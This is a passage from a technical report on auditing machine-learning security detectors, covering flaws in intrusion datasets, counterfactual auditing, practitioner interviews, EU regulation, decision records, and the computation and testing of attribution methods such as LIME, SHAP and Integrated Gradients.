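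Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of CIC-IDS2017. Models trained on the corrected version did better, so the errors had made scores hard to interpret rather than simply inflating them. Two vendors who both quote a result on "CIC-IDS2017" may also have used different versions of the data. The leftover flows also appear in the dataset's 2018 successor. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reviewed both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*.

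In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) inspected seven widely used intrusion data sets and found suspect design choices in all of them. Some contained attacks launched against closed ports, millions of near-duplicate flows, or features that revealed the label. They also reviewed 38 papers that used these data sets and found that few of the papers' authors had looked at the underlying traffic.

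LUCID, a neural network for detecting distributed denial-of-service attacks, reads 100 numbers per flow and had an accuracy of 99.7% on CIC-IDS2017. Flood and colleagues matched this with a random forest that used only three numbers: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. Every denial-of-service attack in the data had requested the same web page, so nearly all the replies were about 11,595 bytes long, and no benign flow had a reply of that length. LUCID may still be better than a simple model on realistic traffic, but this test could not show it.

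The same weakness can distort research on evasion. An attack called AJSMA uses a model's gradients to alter flow features, and its developers tested it on the UNSW-NB15 data set. Flood and colleagues compared it with a trivial attack that gave every malicious flow the protocol and time-to-live values of benign traffic. The trivial attack needed no knowledge of the model and always succeeded. AJSMA succeeded every time against the network whose gradients it used, but only 79% of the time against other networks and 17% against decision trees. A high evasion rate on this data set is therefore poor evidence that an attack is sophisticated, or that a detector would be weak elsewhere.

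Newer data sets may avoid some of these faults, but *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) notes that many remain largely unknown and unanalysed.

Poor data is only one way to get a misleading result. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues list ten pitfalls and look for them in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. The cases above include four of them: unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, spurious correlations and tests confined to the laboratory. Another pitfall is a weak baseline. On the Mirai data, a boxplot, which flags values far outside the usual range, did about as well as Kitsune.

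Researchers can also train a model on information it would not have once deployed, such as files that appeared after the ones in the test, or adjust its settings using the test data. The remaining pitfalls are using unsuitable performance measures, ignoring the base rate, and failing to consider how an attacker would respond. An auditor can check for most of these from documents alone, but spotting a spurious correlation usually requires some explanation of what the model relies on.

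### How one explanation can replace thousands of queries

Suppose an auditor suspects that a detector relies on the sender's country. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the auditor can send it pairs of inputs that differ only in the country and see whether any pair gets two different verdicts. If a share ε of all possible pairs do, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss the effect is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs about

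*n* = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

pairs. For an effect in one pair per thousand and a 5% risk of missing it, that is about 3,000 pairs.

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked how much explanations would reduce this work. They considered counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would receive the opposite verdict. For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual is enough.

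Suppose a detector has three features with weights of 2, 0 and −1, and raises an alert when the score reaches 3. The input (3, 5, 1) scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. The shortest path to the decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. The nearest input with the opposite verdict lies just past (2.2, 5, 1.4), where the score is 3. The second feature hasn't changed, so its weight must be zero and the detector doesn't use it. The other two changed by −0.8 and +0.4, so the auditor can also work out the ratio of their weights.

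This proof assumes that features can take any value. With yes/no features, the nearest input may differ in only one heavily weighted feature, and the auditor would learn nothing about the rest. The one-query result also doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their boundaries curve, so a feature that plays no part near one input may determine the verdict on another.

Other explanations helped less. An anchor describes a region around an input in which the verdict stays the same. In the worst case it gives the auditor no more information than the verdict alone, though in one experiment typical anchors more than halved the number of queries. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path an input takes through the tree as the explanation. On a credit-default data set, their auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find that a tree with 1,030 nodes used a person's sex, compared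 with 905 for random testing.

All these results assume that the audited party answers truthfully. If it uses a different, harmless model to answer every query, the auditor cannot tell from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

A party might also give correct verdicts but false explanations, for example because the auditor already has some labelled inputs and would notice a false verdict. To check a counterfactual, the auditor submits it and sees whether the verdict changes, then samples points closer to the original input. If any of these gets the opposite verdict to the original, the counterfactual was not the nearest one. These checks can take more work than the explanations save. The number of samples needed to verify an anchor to within a margin Δ grows with 1/Δ², while the number needed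 to test random pairs for an effect of that size grows with 1/Δ. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise auditors who expect false anchors to test without using anchors.

Counterfactuals also carry a risk specific to security, because the nearest benign-looking version of a malicious file is what an evasion attacker is searching for. This gives a vendor good reason to limit who can request counterfactuals, but not to refuse them to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

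### What security staff want to know

People who work with detectors often want a different kind of explanation. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, engineers, developers and managers, between November 2021 and September 2022. Fourteen had used or designed machine-learning tools for security.

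Participants complained most about false positives. They said that they or their customers would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks because another tool might catch them. Only four named robustness against attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. Most who discussed evasion thought rules were easier to evade than learned models.

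Rules were not always easier to understand, either. An analyst can trace an alert to the rule that caused it, but the rule may be complicated and written by someone else. One manager described having to find a rule's author to ask what it meant. Replacing a neural network with rules therefore does not guarantee that an auditor can understand the system.

Mink and colleagues showed 18 participants four kinds of explanation: the most important features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the history of the flagged object. At least 14 thought each kind would be helpful. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the attack. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the attack.

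The same manager compared an unexplained alert to a car's "check engine light". Participants wanted to know who was attacking, whether the event was linked to earlier ones and which addresses or ports to block. They also worried that explanations would overload analysts, or that wrong ones would lead analysts to dismiss a real attack.

A description of the attacker and the likely damage would help an analyst respond, but it might not show what the model used to reach its verdict. The VPN classifier could have come with an accurate description of VPN traffic and still have reached its verdicts by comparing recording formats. Auditors therefore need to ask vendors whether an "explanation" is meant to describe the threat or to show what the model used.

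The study is too small to show how common these opinions are, and Mink and colleagues don't generalise from it. Participants also reacted to example explanations instead of using them on real alerts, so their approval doesn't show that explanations improve decisions.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a separate interview study of 21 data scientists and engineers, helps explain why companies leave models undefended. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine-learning models, and only one had put any defence in place. Only one tested models for such weaknesses before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. One participant, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed an attacker would have to break into the company's systems before attacking the models.

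The reasons were as much about organisation as knowledge. Courses and project requirements rarely covered the subject, and modelling teams seldom worked with security teams. Nobody was clearly responsible for protecting the models, so some participants assumed it was another team's job. Defences also took time and money and could lower accuracy. Most participants built forecasting, recommendation or similar systems, and people who build malware detectors probably know more about attackers. But an auditor can easily ask a detector's maker who is responsible for evasion testing, and ask to see the results of the last test.

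### What the law requires

European law focuses more on logging, testing and reporting than on explaining a detector's verdicts. The EU's AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, so a malware detector that protects a power company's computers is not high-risk on that ground. A product that also monitors and evaluates employees might still be high-risk, because the Act lists such systems separately. The Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples for borderline products.

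According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Two other EU laws apply to many organisations that use detectors. NIS2 is a directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. In the United States, NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

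| Text | Logging, testing and documentation | Explaining a single verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk systems only) | Automatic logs, technical documentation, and accuracy and robustness requirements that cover adversarial examples | A right to an explanation for people significantly affected by some decisions, but not those based on critical-infrastructure systems |
| NIS2 | Incident handling and reporting, and procedures to assess whether security measures work | No specific duty |
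| DORA | Incident records, root-cause analysis and regular testing | No specific duty |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Recommended |

Data-protection law can also require an explanation when an automated verdict alone leads to a decision that seriously affects a person, such as closing their account. Blocking an attachment would rarely be serious enough.

Reasons are legally relevant even without a general duty to explain. NIS2 requires a final report on a significant incident, normally within a month of the main notification, and the report must include the type of threat or likely root cause. DORA requires financial firms to identify and document the root causes of incidents. If a detector passed the malicious file that started a breach, the firm will struggle to meet these duties without knowing what input the detector received and how it reached its verdict.

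NIST's framework distinguishes between "what happened", how a system reached a decision, and what the decision means to its user. Logs can show what happened. The interviewed analysts mostly wanted to know what the decisions meant to them, while the shortcuts that Trustee exposed concern how the models reached their decisions.

### What a decision record must hold

To reconstruct a verdict, an investigator needs to run the same input through the same system and get the same score. The record of each decision should therefore hold, or point to, the following:

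- The object itself, with its hash and the time the detector received it. For a web page, this includes the screenshot the detector took, because a logo may have appeared a few seconds later.
- The feature values and the version of the software that computed them, since a fault like CICFlowMeter's can change the values.
- The exact version of the model, with any prompt, secret key or random setting that affects its output.
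- The score, the threshold in force at the time and the resulting verdict.
- Every component that handled the object, including any that decided which scanner would examine it, and what each one returned.
- Any explanation shown to the analyst, with the method and settings that produced it. A later run may produce a different one.
- The analyst's decision, the reason given and the action taken.
- Any later correction of the verdict, with its source.

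The operator must also keep the old models and software in a form that still runs.

Storage limits how much data it is practical to keep for an audit. The 2,568 numbers in an EMBER2024 vector take up about 10 kilobytes at four bytes each, so keeping the vectors for a million files a day would need about 10 gigabytes daily before compression. Keeping the files themselves takes far more space. Emails and network traffic also contain personal data.

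An operator that saves space by keeping full records only for alerts will lose the records that an inquiry into a breach most needs, because a missed attack produces no alert. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores, features and hashes for everything, and to keep the objects themselves for a limited period that is longer than intruders usually remain undiscovered. The auditor can test this by choosing old records at random, including some "benign" verdicts, and asking the operator to reproduce their scores.

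## How explanations of a verdict are computed

The explanation stored with a verdict is usually an attribution, which lists how much each feature contributed to the score. Different attribution methods can give different numbers for the same verdict. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides these methods by how much access to the model they need. Black-box methods use only the detector's outputs, so they suit an auditor who has only remote access to a vendor's model. White-box methods also use the model's weights, which the operator of a stand-alone detector usually has.

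To compare the methods, suppose a network detector reads two features of a flow, whether it uses the TCP protocol and whether it contains many SYN flags, which request new TCP connections. A burst of SYN flags may come from a scan or a flood. The detector gives a flow a score of 0.9 if it has both features and 0.1 otherwise. An analyst wants to know why a flow with both features scored 0.9.

### LIME: a simple model around one input

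Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a black-box method that imitates the detector in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain the verdict on an email, LIME makes many copies, deletes a random selection of words from each and has the detector score them. It then fits a linear model *g* that predicts the scores from the words that remain. The weights in *g* are the explanation. LIME chooses them to minimise

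Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Here *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ records which words the copy still contains, and *f* is the detector. The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) gives a copy less influence the greater its distance *D* from the original, and the user sets σ. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight, to keep the list short enough to read.

The two-feature flow has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, the best fit is −0.1 + 0.4 × TCP + 0.4 × SYN, which gives the flow a score of 0.7 instead of the detector's 0.9. If σ is so small that only the nearest copies matter, both weights approach 0.8, because removing either feature lowers the score by that much. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which is not part of the detector.

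Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear model that fits well if the detector's score is highly nonlinear near the input, but software can measure and report the error. They also showed that LIME can expose shortcuts. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity was 94% accurate, but they found with LIME that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

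### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. For a detector, the players are the features and the payout is the score. The contribution of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *M* is the number of features, *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in the set *S* are present, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. This is the same as adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score rises when *i* arrives.

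| Order | Rise from TCP | Rise from many SYN flags |
|---|---|---|
| TCP first | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Many SYN flags first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each feature receives 0.4, and the starting score of 0.1 plus the two contributions gives exactly 0.9. TCP alone leaves the score at 0.1, so its 0.4 doesn't mean that TCP is suspicious.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied Shapley values to machine learning under the name SHAP. They set three conditions for methods that explain a score as a sum of feature contributions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing feature must contribute nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three. They also showed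 that a LIME-style fit produces Shapley values if it weights the copies in a particular way, and they called this method Kernel SHAP.

The proof doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent, and most detectors can't score an input with a missing value. In the table, absent meant "no". Lundberg and Lee instead define *v*(*S*) as the average score of inputs that share the known features. Suppose half of all flows use TCP, and a tenth of those have many SYN flags. The average score is 0.14 for all flows, 0.18 for TCP flows, and 0.9 for flows with many SYN flags, because only TCP has such flags. The same formula now gives TCP 0.02 and the SYN flags 0.74.

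Both calculations are correct. The even split reflects how the detector combines its inputs, while the uneven one reflects how much each feature reveals about the score. Software often assumes that features are independent because it is hard to estimate averages for every combination. It may then score impossible inputs, such as a flow that has many SYN flags but doesn't use TCP.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires considering every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. For the 2,568 features in EMBER2024, that number has 774 digits, so Kernel SHAP scores only a sample of the subsets. If a detector is linear and its features are independent, each feature's contribution can be calculated directly as its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. In the earlier four-feature malware detector, feature C had a weight of −1.0.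 If 60% of files have C, a file without it receives a contribution of −1.0 × (0 − 0.6) = +0.6 from C. An analyst may therefore see a high contribution from a feature the file doesn't contain.

### Integrated Gradients

A simpler white-box method uses the gradient of the score as the explanation. This fails where the score has levelled off. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1 as the feature increases further. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the entire score.

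Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this with Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline input *x*′ that stands for the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The software moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*xᵢ* ] dα

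In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the change of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. The contributions always add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

If the network computes the flow's score as 0.1 + 0.8 × TCP × SYN, a baseline with neither feature attributes 0.4 to each, while a baseline of ordinary TCP traffic attributes all 0.8 to the SYN flags. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but both of these score 0.1, so that advice doesn't favor either one. An analyst who wants to know how a flow differs from normal traffic would probably prefer the TCP baseline.

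Integrated Gradients can also disagree with Shapley values computed from the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score equal to the smaller of two features, with values of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole score to the smaller feature, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. The researchers call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

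The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients also argued that it was the only method of its kind to meet certain mathematical conditions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. The method still works as before, but a vendor who calls it "the only principled choice" should say which conditions that claim rests on.

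Warnecke and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four security models, which detected Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable source code. They judged Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation the best overall. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, keeping the score's total the same at every layer. The models had only four to six layers, so the ranking may not hold for today's much larger networks.

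### LEMNA: dependent features

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a black-box method for security data. They objected that LIME fits a single straight line and treats features as independent, whereas the meaning of a byte in a program depends on its neighbours. LEMNA scores altered copies as LIME does, but fits a weighted mixture of *K* linear models:

*f*(*x*) ≈ Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · *x* + εₖ)

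The explanation comes from whichever of these models fits best near the input. A constraint called fused lasso, Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ *S*, limits how much the weights of adjacent features can differ, so bytes that form one instruction tend to receive similar weights.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a network that finds where functions begin in compiled programs, a routine step in malware analysis. In one case, the network correctly identified a function that followed four bytes with the value 90, and LEMNA marked those bytes as the most important. Each is an instruction that does nothing, and compilers insert them to align the next function. In other cases, Guo and colleagues matched the highlighted bytes to other rules that specialists already knew, such as the instructions with which many functions begin.

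They report that LEMNA was more accurate than LIME, and that SHAP was slower and performed worse than LIME. However, a later review by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023), *SoK*, cites Warnecke and colleagues' comparison as evidence that LEMNA may perform less well than LIME and SHAP in security applications.

Fused lasso also handles only dependence between neighbours in a sequence, which suits bytes. In a flow record, total bytes and mean packet size are related wherever they appear in the list, but reordering the columns would change which features the constraint ties together. Guo and colleagues relaxed the constraint for a PDF detector whose 135 features were fairly independent by raising *S* from 0.0001 to 10,000.

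### Counterfactuals, similar cases and readable rules

To find a counterfactual for an alert, software searches for the input *x*′ closest to *x* whose score *f*(*x*′) is below the threshold τ. For the two-feature flow, one answer is the same flow without the many SYN flags. Another is a flow with many SYN flags that doesn't use TCP, which is just as close but can't exist. To exclude impossible flows, the search needs the same constraints as a realistic evasion attack.

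DeepAID explains an anomaly detector's output by finding the normal input nearest to the anomaly. Bhusal and colleagues applied it to a model that reads ten events from a system log and predicts the next one. DeepAID replaced a single event, an exception in a data-transfer component, with "Verification succeeded". The analyst saw one changed line, whereas the attribution methods gave a weight to each of the ten events.

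An explanation can also consist of known examples. The simplest method retrieves the training inputs most similar to the new one. Some detectors also have typical examples, or prototypes, built into the model. Briguglio and Saad (2020), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Malware Detectors Which Leverage N-gram Analysis*, describe ways to find the training examples that most influenced a model. One can retrain the model without an example and see how its predictions change, or estimate the effect without retraining. If a verdict is wrong and an influential example was mislabeled, that label may have caused the error.

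Software can explain a whole model by training a small decision tree or set of rules to copy the model's verdicts, as Trustee does. For the two-feature detector, the result would be a single rule that raises an alert if the flow uses TCP and has many SYN flags.

A tree trained on the true labels is a separate detector, but it can still provide useful evidence. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, trained a large ensemble of trees and a single nine-node tree on the same botnet traffic. The ensemble had a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, and the small tree 83.6%. The small tree relied on each flow's source port and start time, and SHAP indicated that the ensemble relied heavily on the same two features. The start time was a calendar timestamp, so every future flow would have a later value than any in the training data. Both models had learned a shortcut, which was directly visible in the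 small tree.

### What an analyst sees and can check

What an explanation looks like depends on the detector's inputs.

| Task | Typical display | What a person can check without the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, from raw bytes | Highlighted stretches of the file | What the code there does |
| Malware, from features | Imported functions or document properties, with weights | Whether the file has them, and what they are for |
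| Network intrusion | Flow statistics, such as many short connections | The same statistics, recomputed from stored packets |
| Phishing page | A highlighted brand logo beside the page's address | Whether the brand owns that address |
| Phishing email | Marked words | Whether the words make a false claim or an unusual request |

The easiest explanation to check is a brand's logo on a page whose address doesn't belong to that brand. Nadeem and colleagues describe how Phishpedia, one of the visual detectors discussed earlier, marks the logo it recognised on the page. Anyone can look up the brand's real address and compare it with the page's, and a mismatch is good evidence of phishing whatever the model's score.

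Byte sequences are much harder to interpret. Briguglio and Saad trained a linear model to sort malware into families by the presence of six-byte sequences. For the Kelihos family, the sequence with the largest weight was 00008B5DE43B, at 4.39. A weight *w* in this type of model multiplies the odds by e^*w*, so this sequence makes the odds that a file belongs to Kelihos about 81 times as high. If the odds were one to a thousand without the sequence, the probability with it would be only about 7%. The bytes include an ordinary instruction that copies a value from memory, so an analyst learns almost nothing from them about what the malware does. Another heavily weighted sequence contains the text "LoadL", probably from LoadLibrary, a Windows function that loads additional code. An analyst can look up that function, but many legitimate programs use it too.

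These checks confirm that a feature is present and establish what it means, but they don't show that the detector used it. Testing this requires changing the feature and running the detector again. A counterfactual supplies the altered input, but attributions need more elaborate tests of faithfulness and stability.

Even a specialist can find a display of attributions hard to read. Bhusal and colleagues showed coloured attributions for the log model to an expert with more than ten years' experience, who needed help with the colours and wanted to know how confident each method was. A malware expert asked for real examples and a description in words. They interviewed only one expert per task, so the interviews suggest what to test but don't show how common these problems are.

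### Access, cost and randomness

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation | Random? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Scores | Often thousands of scored copies | Yes | Short list of weights |
| Kernel SHAP | Scores | Depends on the sample; exact values are rarely feasible | Yes, if sampled | Contributions that add up to the score |
| Integrated Gradients | Weights | 20 to 300 calls | No, with a fixed baseline | One number per feature |
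| LEMNA | Scores | 500 copies, about 10 seconds | Yes | Ranked features, often in groups |
| Counterfactual | Scores or weights | A search of uncertain length | Depends on the search | A few changed values |
| Similar cases | Training data | One lookup | Usually not | Known examples |
| Copied tree or rules | Verdicts on many inputs | High once, then very low | Often, in training | Readable if small |

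The time needed to explain a verdict varies greatly with the model. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a verdict from 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes. Explaining the roughly 1,100 daily alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take about three hours of computing at LEMNA's ten seconds each, and explaining all one million verdicts would take 116 days. Operators can therefore explain alerts as they arrive, but have to produce most other explanations on request, from the stored input and model.

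Methods that use random sampling may give a different explanation each time. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly resistant to this because it gives little weight to copies that are far from the original input, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrated sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. An operator can store the random seed, the number that determines which copies the software makes, so that an auditor can reproduce the result. A fixed seed hides the variation, however, so the auditor has to repeat the explanation with other seeds to measure it.

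### Who uses explanations

The reviews by Nadeem and colleagues and by Bhusal and colleagues are both "systematisations of knowledge", which is what SoK stands for. Nadeem and colleagues examined more than 300 papers and classified 75. They identified three groups who use explanations: people who work with a detector, people who design it and attackers. They also found four purposes:

- helping users to make decisions;
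- checking the model;
- checking the explanations themselves;
- attacking the model.

Of the studies, 58% aimed to help users, but only 14% of the reviewed literature tested explanations on people, with a median of eight participants. In 17 cases the researchers didn't say who the explanation was for. The intended user matters because a designer looking for shortcuts can work with a list of 135 weighted features, but an analyst with a queue of alerts can't. Bhusal and colleagues tested the methods and gave their output a low rating for helping someone act on log anomalies and a low to medium rating for malware.

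In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used attributions to choose which flow features their universal perturbation would change, so an explanation meant for defenders can also guide an attacker. In the same year, Milani Fard studied malware explanations written by language models. Such explanations may be easier to read than a list of weights, but an auditor can treat them as the reason for a verdict only if their claims can be traced to the detector's own calculation.

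## When explanations fail or mislead

Researchers mostly test attributions for faithfulness, stability and agreement, and a method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Testing an explanation

To test faithfulness, software replaces a group of features with neutral baseline values and records how far the score falls. If the attributions are faithful, the groups with the largest total attribution should cause the largest falls. After trying many groups, the software calculates

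faithfulness = corr( Σ_{*i*∈*B*} φᵢ , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*_B) )

where *B* is a group of features, φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, and *x*_B is the input after the replacement. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near zero means that the attributions don't predict the detector's behaviour, and a negative value means that the features listed as most important tend to matter least.

To test the stability of explanations, an auditor can explain the same input several times and compare the lists of top features. The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0.67 for two lists of five features with four in common. The auditor can also explain slightly different inputs that receive the same verdict. The largest resulting change in the attributions is the maximum sensitivity, and lower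 values indicate more stable explanations.

Tests of agreement compare an explanation with one from another method, or with what experts consider important.

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, 2025) measured the faithfulness, maximum sensitivity and agreement with experts of explanations for real alerts from a university security centre in Estonia. They trained a neural network to separate important alerts from irrelevant ones, then explained 2,000 of its classifications with four methods. One was DeepLIFT, a white-box method that compares each unit's response to the input with its response to a reference input. The centre's analysts had named five features they use to judge alerts, and the last column shows how many of these appeared among each method's top five.

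| Method | Faithfulness | Maximum sensitivity | Analysts' features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.362 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.025 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.177 | 34% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.001 | 68% |

DeepLIFT did best on all three measures. Integrated Gradients was the least faithful, although Warnecke and colleagues had judged it one of the best methods on other security models. A vendor who cites a published ranking therefore has to test the method on the specific detector as well.

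Agreement with analysts is also limited evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. If the network had learned a shortcut, a faithful explanation would list that shortcut and differ from the analysts' reasoning. High stability can be just as uninformative, since a program that listed the same five features for every alert would be perfectly stable.

Measures of explanation quality can also be unreliable. Kalakoti and colleagues calculated what share of the total attribution fell on the analysts' features. For DeepLIFT, the mean was 0.78 and the standard deviation was 25, which is impossible for a true share because it must lie between 0 and 1. The calculation divides by the total attribution, which can be close to zero when positive and negative attributions cancel out.

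### Explanations that depend on impossible inputs

Explanation methods use the detector's scores for altered copies of an input, and some of those copies could never exist. In the earlier two-feature example, a flow scored 0.9 if it used TCP and contained many SYN flags, and 0.1 otherwise. Each feature received a Shapley value of 0.4. That calculation used the score for a flow with many SYN flags that doesn't use TCP, which is impossible because SYN flags are part of TCP.

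Suppose a second detector gives that impossible flow a score of 0.7 and is otherwise identical.

| Order | Rise from TCP | Rise from many SYN flags |
|---|---|---|
| TCP first | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Many SYN flags first | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The attributions change from 0.4 each to 0.1 and 0.7, although the two detectors agree on every flow that could occur. LIME also gives 0.1 and 0.7 if it weights all four copies equally. The other version of the Shapley calculation, which averages over flows that do occur, gives 0.02 and 0.74 for both detectors because it never uses the impossible flow.

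In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call domain blindness. An explanation method is domain-blind if the detector's response to an input that breaks the rules of network traffic can change the explanation. Training data contains no such inputs, so training doesn't directly determine how a detector responds to them.

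They also proved that the problem can't arise under certain conditions. If two detectors respond identically to every input that obeys a stated set of rules, then an explanation method that uses only responses to such inputs, and makes the same random choices both times, must return the same explanation for both detectors. The proof follows the method step by step. Starting from the same input, the method scores the same first copy, receives the same response and chooses the same next copy, and this continues until it stops. For methods that use gradients, the detectors' gradients must match too.

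Conversely, if one response to a rule-breaking input can change the result, then agreement on every valid input doesn't guarantee the same explanation.

The faithfulness test can have the same flaw. Removing TCP from the example flow produces the impossible flow again. For the second detector, removing TCP lowers the score by 0.2, and removing the SYN flags or both features lowers it by 0.8. The corresponding attributions are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, so the correlation is 0.99. For the first detector, every removal lowers the score by 0.8, so the correlation is undefined because the drops don't vary. The second detector's explanation therefore gets a nearly perfect mark and the first's gets no mark, even though the two detectors behave identically in use.

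### What the protocol-aware audit found

El-Mahmoud and colleagues adapted four explanation methods to account for the rules of network traffic. For example, a flow's largest packet can't be smaller than its mean packet, and TCP flags must be zero in a flow that doesn't use TCP. Their version of LIME generates altered copies of a flow using realistic combinations of protocol and settings, then repairs any that still break a rule. Their versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT start from a real training flow near the decision threshold instead of a record of zeros, but may still use some invalid intermediate inputs.

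The researchers compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on four data sets and three kinds of detector: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The table shows LIME's repeatability, measured by the Jaccard overlap of its top features across repeated explanations of the same flow. Each cell gives the standard result first.

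| Data set | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 |

Standard LIME had perfect repeatability in six of the 12 settings, where the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575. An auditor who accepted the perfect scores would have missed how much the explanation depends on how LIME generates its copies. In the other six settings, average repeatability rose from 0.31 to 0.58 with the protocol-aware version, so it didn't make LIME less repeatable in general. The protocol-aware version changed both the sampling and the repair, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

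LIME's faithfulness score changed sign in five of the 12 settings, four times from positive to negative. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it fell from 0.49 to −0.30 with the protocol-aware explanation, a worse score. These scores can't establish which version was more faithful, because the test replaced features with their average values, which can also break protocol rules.

Different combinations of detector and explanation method rarely agreed. The rank correlation across all pairs averaged 0.26 to 0.31, depending on the data set. Some of the disagreement came from the detectors, but LIME and SHAP also disagreed about the same neural network on NSL-KDD, with a correlation of −0.14. The protocol-aware versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9 on three data sets, but this is not independent confirmation because both used the same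 kind of starting flow.

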